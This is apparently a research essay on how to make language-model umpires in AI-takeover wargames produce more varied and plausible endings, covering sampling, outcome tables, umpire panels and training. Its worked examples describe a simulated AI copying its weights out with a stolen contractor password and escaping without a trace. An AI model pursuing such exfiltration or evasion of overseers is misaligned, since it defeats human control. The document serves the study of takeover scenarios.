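These calculations all describe one umpire. If umpire A never lets a government enforce a shutdown, the 3/n limit for that ending will keep falling as A runs more games, and a reader could easily mistake the low limit for evidence that enforced shutdowns are unlikely in reality. If umpire B produces the ending in 4% of its games, splitting 100 runs equally between A and B would give an 87% chance of seeing it at least once, but any ending that neither umpire produces would still be missing.

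### A design for comparing umpires

Nobody has yet measured all of this in a takeover game. A good study would keep the scenario and the players' moves the same, change the umpire, and repeat the game often enough to separate each umpire's consistent tendencies from random variation. It might use three scripts of moves and four umpire models from different companies, with 25 runs of each combination, for 300 runs in total. One script isn't enough, because an umpire's outcomes may look repetitive only because the script leaves little room for others.

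People should umpire the same scripts as the models. Ten wargamers could each umpire all three, which would produce 30 games. These games would measure how much facilitators differ from each other, which is the fair comparison for the differences between models. They can't measure how much one facilitator would vary on a repeat, because a person can't umpire the same script twice without remembering the first time. Coders could also check whether one facilitator's three games resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. The comparison is expensive, but without it a low score for the models might only mean that the scripts left little room for variation.

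The umpire must not also be a coder, because a narrator that scores its own stories, as the one in Engels and colleagues' game did, may find in them whatever it put there. Coders also shouldn't be told which umpire produced which run. People could code a sample and models the rest. A simple check on model coders is to compare judges from different model families. *GENSTRAT* (2026) re-scores the same 869 records of game play with four judges from three companies' model families, and finds that judges from different families agree as closely as judges from the same one. Coders should also have to detect planted duplicates before they rate takeovers. In Sui and colleagues' version of this test, judges scored sets of endings from 1 to 5. They gave 1 to sets of identical copies, about the middle score to half-duplicated sets, and the top scores only to endings drawn from different stories.

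The study also has to record the umpire's exact setup. Epstein suggests that anyone who uses AI judges publish an "adjudication statement" that gives the umpiring method, the exact model version and settings, the prompt, and how many rulings change when repeated. He couldn't complete one for his own experiment because he hadn't logged the temperature or the exact model versions. His statistics do set a good example by treating each game as the unit of analysis, since the 42 rulings in one of his games share a scenario and a history and so provide much less information than 42 independent observations.

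### Fixed moves or live players

With scripted moves, any difference between two runs must come from the umpire or from chance. But a script can't respond to what happens in the game. If the umpire rules in month two that the AI failed to copy itself out, the script may still have the copy renting more servers in month five. The umpire then has to reject the move or explain it away, and either could make stories that had diverged more similar again. A scripted study may therefore understate how much an umpire's endings would vary in a real game.

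Live players let the stories diverge. An AI player whose copying failed might try bribery instead, and a government that heard about the attempt might shut the company down. Because the variety in such games comes from both the players and the umpire, Epstein used scripts instead of live players.

That is a good reason to use scripts when studying rulings, but it matters less when studying endings, because the consequences of earlier rulings are also effects of the umpire. If researchers assign umpires to live games at random and keep the player models the same, a difference in endings that is too large for chance must come from the change of umpire. However, they can't tell which ruling caused the difference.

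As a compromise, a branching script uses fixed rules to choose each move based on earlier rulings, such as "if the copying failed, try to bribe the contractor". The players then react sensibly and always in the same way, so any differences between games still come from the umpire or chance. But the script includes only the reactions its writer thought of in advance. It is probably best to use scripts to measure how much the rulings and narration vary, then run a smaller set of live games to see whether the differences grow or fade.

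### Scoring differences in meaning

The study closest to a repeated test of free text in a wargame is *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024). It used the Taiwan Strait crisis from an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, but let models write their advice to the president freely instead of choosing from a list. Each of five models, all now long out of date, answered the same prompt 20 times, which gives 190 pairs of answers. The study repeated this 20 times for each model.

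They compared the answers with BERTScore, which matches each token in one text to the token in the other with the most similar meaning in context. It gives about 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones. Their inconsistency score is

the average of 1 − BERTScore over all pairs.

To interpret the numbers, the researchers had a model rewrite a set of unrelated answers in different ways, then scored each new version against the original.

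| Change to the text | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.08 |
| Reordered words or sentences | 0.17 |
| Changed meaning, similar wording | 0.37 |

They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. All five models' advice varied far more than synonyms or reordering would explain. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency in the four models they tested this way, but didn't remove it. The advice varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses made sense. An umpire's score could fall for the same reason, so scores from different scenarios aren't directly comparable.

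The way the answers were scored may partly explain why this seems to conflict with the evidence that models repeat themselves. The synonyms and reorderings were both changes to a finished text. Two answers written from scratch can make the same recommendation with hardly a phrase in common, and the researchers didn't test how such a pair would score. In one example they print, a pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. Both recommend talks through the United Nations and stronger defences for the same naval task force. They differ on other points, such as whether to withdraw a damaged destroyer, but someone using a coding sheet would probably record them as similar plans.

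Shrivastava and colleagues studied advice from players rather than rulings from an umpire. Their method would be easy to apply to umpires, since researchers could give an umpire the same moves 20 times and score the narrations. They would first need a better baseline, such as the scores for pairs of people who each write up the same month of play without seeing the other's version. If those pairs typically scored 0.5, an umpire that scored 0.5 might be telling the same story every time in different words.

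### Variety and realism

A set of runs can vary widely in their moves and still all end the same way. In Andric's *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), models played five parties who negotiated over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided whatever was unresolved. A fixed rule, rather than a model acting as umpire, classified the endings. In one scenario, about rationing electricity in an emergency, all 15 runs of DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode on ended without agreement, although the model seemed to bargain in earnest. Each run followed a different sequence of moves, and the parties softened their positions in 93% of the runs. The mix of moves had an entropy of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as high as in runs that reached agreement.

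Agreement was possible under the same rules. Simple scripted negotiators that conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of a similar scenario. Models reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs when they kept short private notes on concessions and open issues, and in 1 of 315 runs when they didn't.

Andric therefore proposes checking the endings for plausibility as well as variety. Some real negotiations succeed and others fail, so a model is suspect if nearly all its runs succeed or nearly all fail. If all 15 of a model's runs fail, its underlying failure rate is above 80% with 95% confidence, whereas American agencies that negotiate rules with the affected parties fall short of full consensus about two-thirds of the time. The notes didn't make the models realistic either. With them, Gemini went from never agreeing to compromising in 42 of 45 runs, which also fails the check.

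These results show that a researcher could easily create artificial variety by pooling runs from different settings. In one scenario, all 15 of Gemini's runs with reasoning on ended without agreement, and all 15 of its runs with notes ended in compromise. Together, those 30 runs have an effective number of 2.0, the highest possible for two endings, and they would pass the plausibility check. But neither group looks like real bargaining, and the split is even only because the researcher chose to run 15 of each.

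The same could happen when somebody tries to make a takeover umpire's endings more varied. Suppose a new prompt changes how 100 runs split among four endings, from 80, 10, 5 and 5 to 40, 20, 20 and 20, which raises the effective number from 2.0 to 3.8. Reviewers find that all 40 runs with either of two rarer endings depend on something impossible, such as a company building a chip factory in a month. Without those runs, the effective number is 1.9, slightly lower than before the change.

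Friedman and Dieng likewise advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. There are no real takeovers to compare the runs with, but reviewers can still check individual events against known limits and the facts of the scenario. They should have to name the limit a run breaks or the fact it contradicts. If they could reject a run just for seeming unlikely, they would also throw out the unfamiliar futures the study was looking for.

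## Ways to make the simulated futures more varied

The easiest way to get different futures from an umpire is to vary the scenario each game starts from. In their CSIS article, Jensen, Atalan and Tadross write that China always wins a crisis game that starts with China committed to war and fully mobilised, American forces out of position and American politicians divided. A takeover game that always begins with stolen weights and a secretive AI could also end the same way every time.

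Openings picked at random tend to leave gaps, so it helps to vary them systematically. Suppose a team picks four features of the opening: how closely the company monitors its AI, who else has the weights, how worried the government is, and how far behind the nearest rival is. With three settings for each, there are 81 possible openings. The team can run only nine of them by using an orthogonal array, a set chosen so that every setting of one feature appears exactly once with every setting of each other feature. Nine openings are enough to estimate each feature's average effect, but not to tell whether two features matter only in combination.

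A simpler method, tried in the four-company race simulation, is to schedule outside shocks. When researchers in the game made a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally, the companies tended to become more open. When the United States nationalised part of its computing power and China put its labs under state oversight, the companies focused on accumulating resources. These were preliminary observations from three-turn games, and the developers didn't measure how varied the endings were.

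A new opening may not change the ending if the umpire tends strongly toward certain endings. And if each of the nine openings always leads to its own ending, the full set will look varied even though the umpire produces only one ending per opening. The team should therefore calculate the effective number of endings within each opening as well as across all nine.

### Characters and events from outside the umpire

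If the umpire's model also writes the openings, they may share its habits. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports this problem in rewording requests to test AI email assistants. When asked for one rewrite at a time, the model kept using the same stock opening. The solution was to ask for six rewrites at once, each with a different framing from a prepared menu, and have code rotate through the menu. From the acceptable rewrites, the code then favoured the one whose opening words it had kept least often so far.

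A takeover game could use the same method for its cast. People write a list of who might first notice the AI's escape, such as an accountant, a journalist, an insurer, a foreign intelligence service or nobody at all, and code draws one for each run. Without the "nobody" entry, every game would have a warning. The list should also include what each character can do, because an accountant who can stop payments but can't access the servers will change the game more than an engineer with a new name.

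Keeping a running count of what earlier games used would vary the characters further and make up for the umpire's lack of memory between games. But the games would no longer be independent, so nobody could use them to estimate how often the umpire produces a given ending.

People can also write branches that the umpire rarely narrates, such as a court enforcing a shutdown order within a week, or a rival government handing back stolen weights. Code then inserts a branch in a fixed share of runs, and the team later adjusts the results for how likely that branch is. Suppose 40 of 80 ordinary runs end in takeover, along with 4 of 20 runs with a rare branch. Takeover then occurs in 44% of all runs. If the team thinks the branch has a 2% chance of happening, the corrected figure is 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 20%, or 49.4%. The 2% is a guess, but the team writes it down and anyone can change it.

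No one seems to have tested human-written branches with a model umpire. An umpire might narrate the court order and then have a higher court overturn it a turn later, as the film narrators did when players threatened the plot. The people writing the branches use clichés too, so it is safer for several of them to write separately before comparing lists.

### Asking for several outcomes at once

An umpire normally narrates one outcome. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. Their standard prompt asks for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but that asking for a distribution brings its answers closer to the range it learned before post-training.

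In creative-writing tests, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those produced by asking for one at a time. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to have helped more.

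Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured the variety of one 70-billion-parameter model's poems at different stages of its training. The poems scored 45.4% before post-training. After training on preferences, they scored 10.8% when the model wrote one poem at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling. So much of the variety was still in the model, but even with verbalized sampling the score was about a third lower than before post-training.

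Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. In their collection of metaphors about time, 132 of the 750 answers gave several metaphors, though the prompt had asked for only one. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all answers, but 1.9 among those that gave a single metaphor. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, and they criticise Jiang and colleagues for concluding that the remedy had to be training.

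*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retested verbalized sampling, which asks the model to give a probability with each answer, and the results were less favourable to using probabilities. It compared the method with a plain request to list every answer the model could think of. Each method was scored on coverage, which is the total quality of all the distinct answers as a percentage of the best possible total. With 200 answers to each open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 24.8% with the plain list and 17.5% with a version of the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B scored 26.1% and 25.5%. The wording of the prompt explains most of GPT-4o's gap, because GPT-4o still scored only 16.9% when the probabilities were removed from the original prompt.

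Asking for a long list of answers can also lower their quality. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each question, asking for all the answers at once raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 out of 50. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers further down the list were worse. Five outcomes per ruling are probably enough for an umpire.

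### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A game needs the probabilities even if a plain list is just as varied, because the outcomes of a hack aren't all equally likely. The probabilities also matter more in a game than in a poem, because a die roll based on them decides what happens next. In the donation experiment, Zhang, Yu and colleagues got good results both by drawing among five replies in proportion to their stated probabilities and by drawing evenly among however many replies the model wrote. But in a wargame, drawing evenly among five outcomes would give a 5% outcome a 20% chance.

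The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%, which makes the answers even more varied. This helps find routes to takeover that nobody has considered. If an umpire used it for ordinary rulings, unlikely events would happen far too often.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews evidence that models' stated confidence is often too high and mostly falls between 80% and 100%. It also notes that the checks on verbalized sampling's probabilities covered only closed lists, such as countries or programming languages, and compared the probabilities with how often each answer appears in text. In one such check, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for American states came close to their frequencies in a large collection of training text. This is good evidence that the method recovers patterns in the model's training text, but not that its probabilities suit a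 wargame.

Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers doesn't clearly work better than asking it for probabilities directly. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), counting gave more reliable probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini but didn't help GPT-5.4-nano. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks with human data and found that the distributions models stated directly tended to be more accurate. The main exception was models built to imitate human behaviour. An umpire's stated odds are therefore a reasonable starting point, but someone should check them against records where they exist.

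### One ruling done both ways

In the invented game set in 2029, the AI tries to copy itself to rented servers using a contractor's password. With verbalized sampling, the umpire reads the move and lists five outcomes with their odds. With an outcome table, the designers set the odds before the game starts, and those odds apply to any attempt to send a very large file out of the company with a stolen password. In both cases, code rolls a 100-sided die to pick the outcome.

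| Listed by the umpire after reading the move | Rolls | Written before the game | Rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy runs, and a cloud bill later gives it away | 1–45 | The transfer fails and sets off an alarm | 1–35 |
| The copying fails and sets off an alarm | 46–70 | The transfer fails and nobody notices | 36–55 |
| Only part of the weights gets out | 71–85 | Only part of the file gets out | 56–70 |
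| The copy runs and leaves no trace | 86–95 | The file gets out and leaves a record | 71–90 |
| The server company closes the account that day | 96–100 | The file gets out and leaves no trace | 91–100 |

If the die shows 83, only part of the weights gets out under the umpire's list, and the AI has to decide whether to try again. The same roll under the designers' table gets the whole file out and leaves a record that somebody may find.

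If the umpire always narrated the outcome it rated most likely, every run would produce the cloud bill. With the die, the bill appears in 45% of runs, and the effective number of outcomes for this ruling rises from 1 to 3.9. That figure assumes the five outcomes differ. An umpire could easily list five ways for an engineer to notice something odd, so the prompt should ask for outcomes that differ in what the AI controls afterwards and who knows about it.

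The outcome table keeps clever wording and the needs of the plot from changing a move's odds, because the designers set those odds before they know who will make the move or how persuasively. But somebody still has to decide which table a move belongs to, and no table will cover the strangest plans. Every run also draws on the same five outcomes, so a table limits variety as well as bias.

Games for human players have long used tables like this, and Epstein found that models ruled much more consistently when they started from a number in a rulebook. Neither fact shows how a table affects the variety of stories. A sensible compromise is to write tables for the moves designers expect and have the umpire list outcomes for the rest.

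### Changing the umpire

A dice roll can only produce an outcome that the umpire has listed, but a different umpire might list others. The UK defence ministry's *Influence Wargaming Handbook*, which Epstein cites, recommends rotating human umpires, and models are far easier to rotate. It is best to assign an umpire at random to each run and keep it until the end, so that the world stays consistent from turn to turn and researchers can compare the endings that different umpires produce.

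Some evidence suggests that rotating models changes the answers more than rewriting the prompt does. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave nine open-weight models a list of 300 American airports and asked how likely a traveller was to choose each one. When they repeated the question, each model's favourites settled quickly, but different models had different favourites. Switching between sizes of Llama gave distances between the answer distributions of 0.36 to 0.50, where 0 means identical, while changing details of the prompt gave 0.13 to 0.33. The differences were milder in the other two model families, and they don't show which model was right.

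Mixing models does not reliably raise coverage. Liu and colleagues took 50 answers to each question, either all from the best model overall or half from each of the best two. Mixing raised coverage from 23.8% to 25.6% on one set of questions and lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised coverage to 33.0% and 59.6%, but choosing perfectly requires having already scored every model's answers. Their trained system for predicting the best model reached 26.3% on the first set. Choosing more than two models per question brought no further gain.

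### The median and the random draw

A panel can combine its members' odds or pick one member to follow. Taking the median of the odds, which Mouat recommends and Epstein did, keeps one strange estimate from deciding the ruling. That can be a drawback when the aim is to explore different futures.

Suppose an AI's escape plan has five independent steps, all of which must work, and four umpires put each step's chance of success at 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

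| How the panel rules | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| Median of the four at every step | 0.008% |
| One member drawn afresh for each step | 0.36% |
| One member drawn for the whole run | 14.8% |

If code uses the panel's median, the escape happens about once in 13,000 runs. If code instead draws one member for the whole run, the escape happens in about one run in seven, almost always under the fourth umpire. Drawing a new member for each step removes most of this increase, because the AI would need a generous umpire several times in a row. Code can also draw a member to write the narration, since it can't take the median of four stories.

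The fourth umpire may be wrong. Its runs are worth keeping because they show what would follow if escape were easy, but the report on the game should list results by umpire. A pooled figure of 14.8% would hide that three of the four umpires gave the plan almost no chance. If a team needs one best estimate for a single ruling, the median is usually safer.

### Mistakes that models share

Both methods work best when the umpires make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that picks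 the best model from each of four companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much this weakens a panel. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, four models would be worth 1.8, and no panel, however large, could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

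The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

Judging sentences is very different from judging a cyberattack, and nobody can calculate φ for takeover rulings without knowing the right answers. Still, umpires that disagree about who finds the breach could all assume that an AI can persuade any engineer. Kohli reports 5.8 effective votes for people judging the same items, which is a reason to include some human umpires. They should come from different places, since facilitators who trained together, like those of Intelligence Rising, probably share habits too.

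### Training models to be more varied

Developers, or a team with an open-weight model, can also train a model for variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, by Skobelev, Fithian and Han, does this with ordinary training on human-written examples. They measure the result with the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is Σ p_i² if answer i has probability p_i. The ratio R is the model's chance of a match divided by the chance for people. A model with R = 1 repeats itself as often as people do, and one with R = 2 has half as many effective choices as people do. In the earlier example of three endings, where training shifted the odds from 50, 30 and 20% to 66, 24 and 11%, R is 1.3 relative to the original odds.

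Training on answers to three large social surveys brought the typical R of four small models close to 1 when there was enough data. Three of the four had started between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the models' R started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. The method needs a large sample of the variety it is meant to reproduce, and there is no such sample of AI takeovers. A team could train on human umpires' rulings instead, but the model would learn those umpires' habits.

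Other methods change what training rewards. *PRISM* (2026) lists several for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Developers can give extra reward for rare outcomes or answers that differ in meaning, or use a training objective that penalises leaving possibilities out. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead restores selected layers of a post-trained model. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied, and it still helped when the researchers added verbalized sampling.

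Increasing variety this way may lower quality, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) advises judging the two together. The loss has been small where researchers could check it. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, precision stayed high. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety only among programs that a computer could parse, so their result doesn't cover broken ones. None of these studies tested whether a model could still follow instructions and remember the players' plans for eight turns, as an umpire must. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the training step that taught a 70-billion-parameter model to follow instructions also removed more than half of its variety.

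A team that runs its own open-weight model could try a plainer format than the usual chat template before doing any training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues identify the chat template as one cause of repetition.

### A protocol for a small team

Suppose three people want to study one takeover scenario without training a model. They write nine openings and choose three umpire models from different companies. They play each combination of opening and umpire four times, for a total of 108 runs. Code randomly selects the cast and outside events, and it inserts a rare branch written by a human into one of every combination's four runs. Outcome tables determine the results of moves the team expected. For other moves, the umpire lists five possible outcomes with probabilities, and code uses those probabilities to select one at random.

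They also play 27 baseline runs, one for each combination, in which the umpire simply narrates what happens. To see whether the changes helped, they compare these with 27 of the new runs that have no rare branch, again one per combination. The two sets are the same size because larger sets show more distinct endings. At 20 minutes per transcript, coding all 135 runs takes 45 hours, or 15 hours each.

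| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Vary the opening and outside shocks | Tried in AI race games, where players changed their strategies. Nobody measured the variety of endings |
| Draw the cast from a list | Text generation only, in rewording requests |
| Insert human-written rare branches | None |
| List outcomes with probabilities and roll a die | Text generation and simulated conversations. Matrix games roll dice against people's odds, but nobody has tested the combination with a model umpire |
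| Use outcome tables | Common in games. Epstein's related test measured consistency, not variety |
| Give each run a different umpire model | One game with scripted moves, which compared rulings but not stories |
| Keep one randomly drawn umpire for a whole run | None |

If the new runs are more varied, the team still has to remove those that break a known limit or contradict the scenario, and then compare again. The team also won't know which change made the difference. Playing another 27 runs without the die and another 27 without the drawn cast would begin to show this.

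A team that can't do all of this should start with the die and a second umpire model. Neither needs much writing, and they address different problems. The die stops an umpire from choosing the same outcome every time, and the second model may list outcomes that the first never would.
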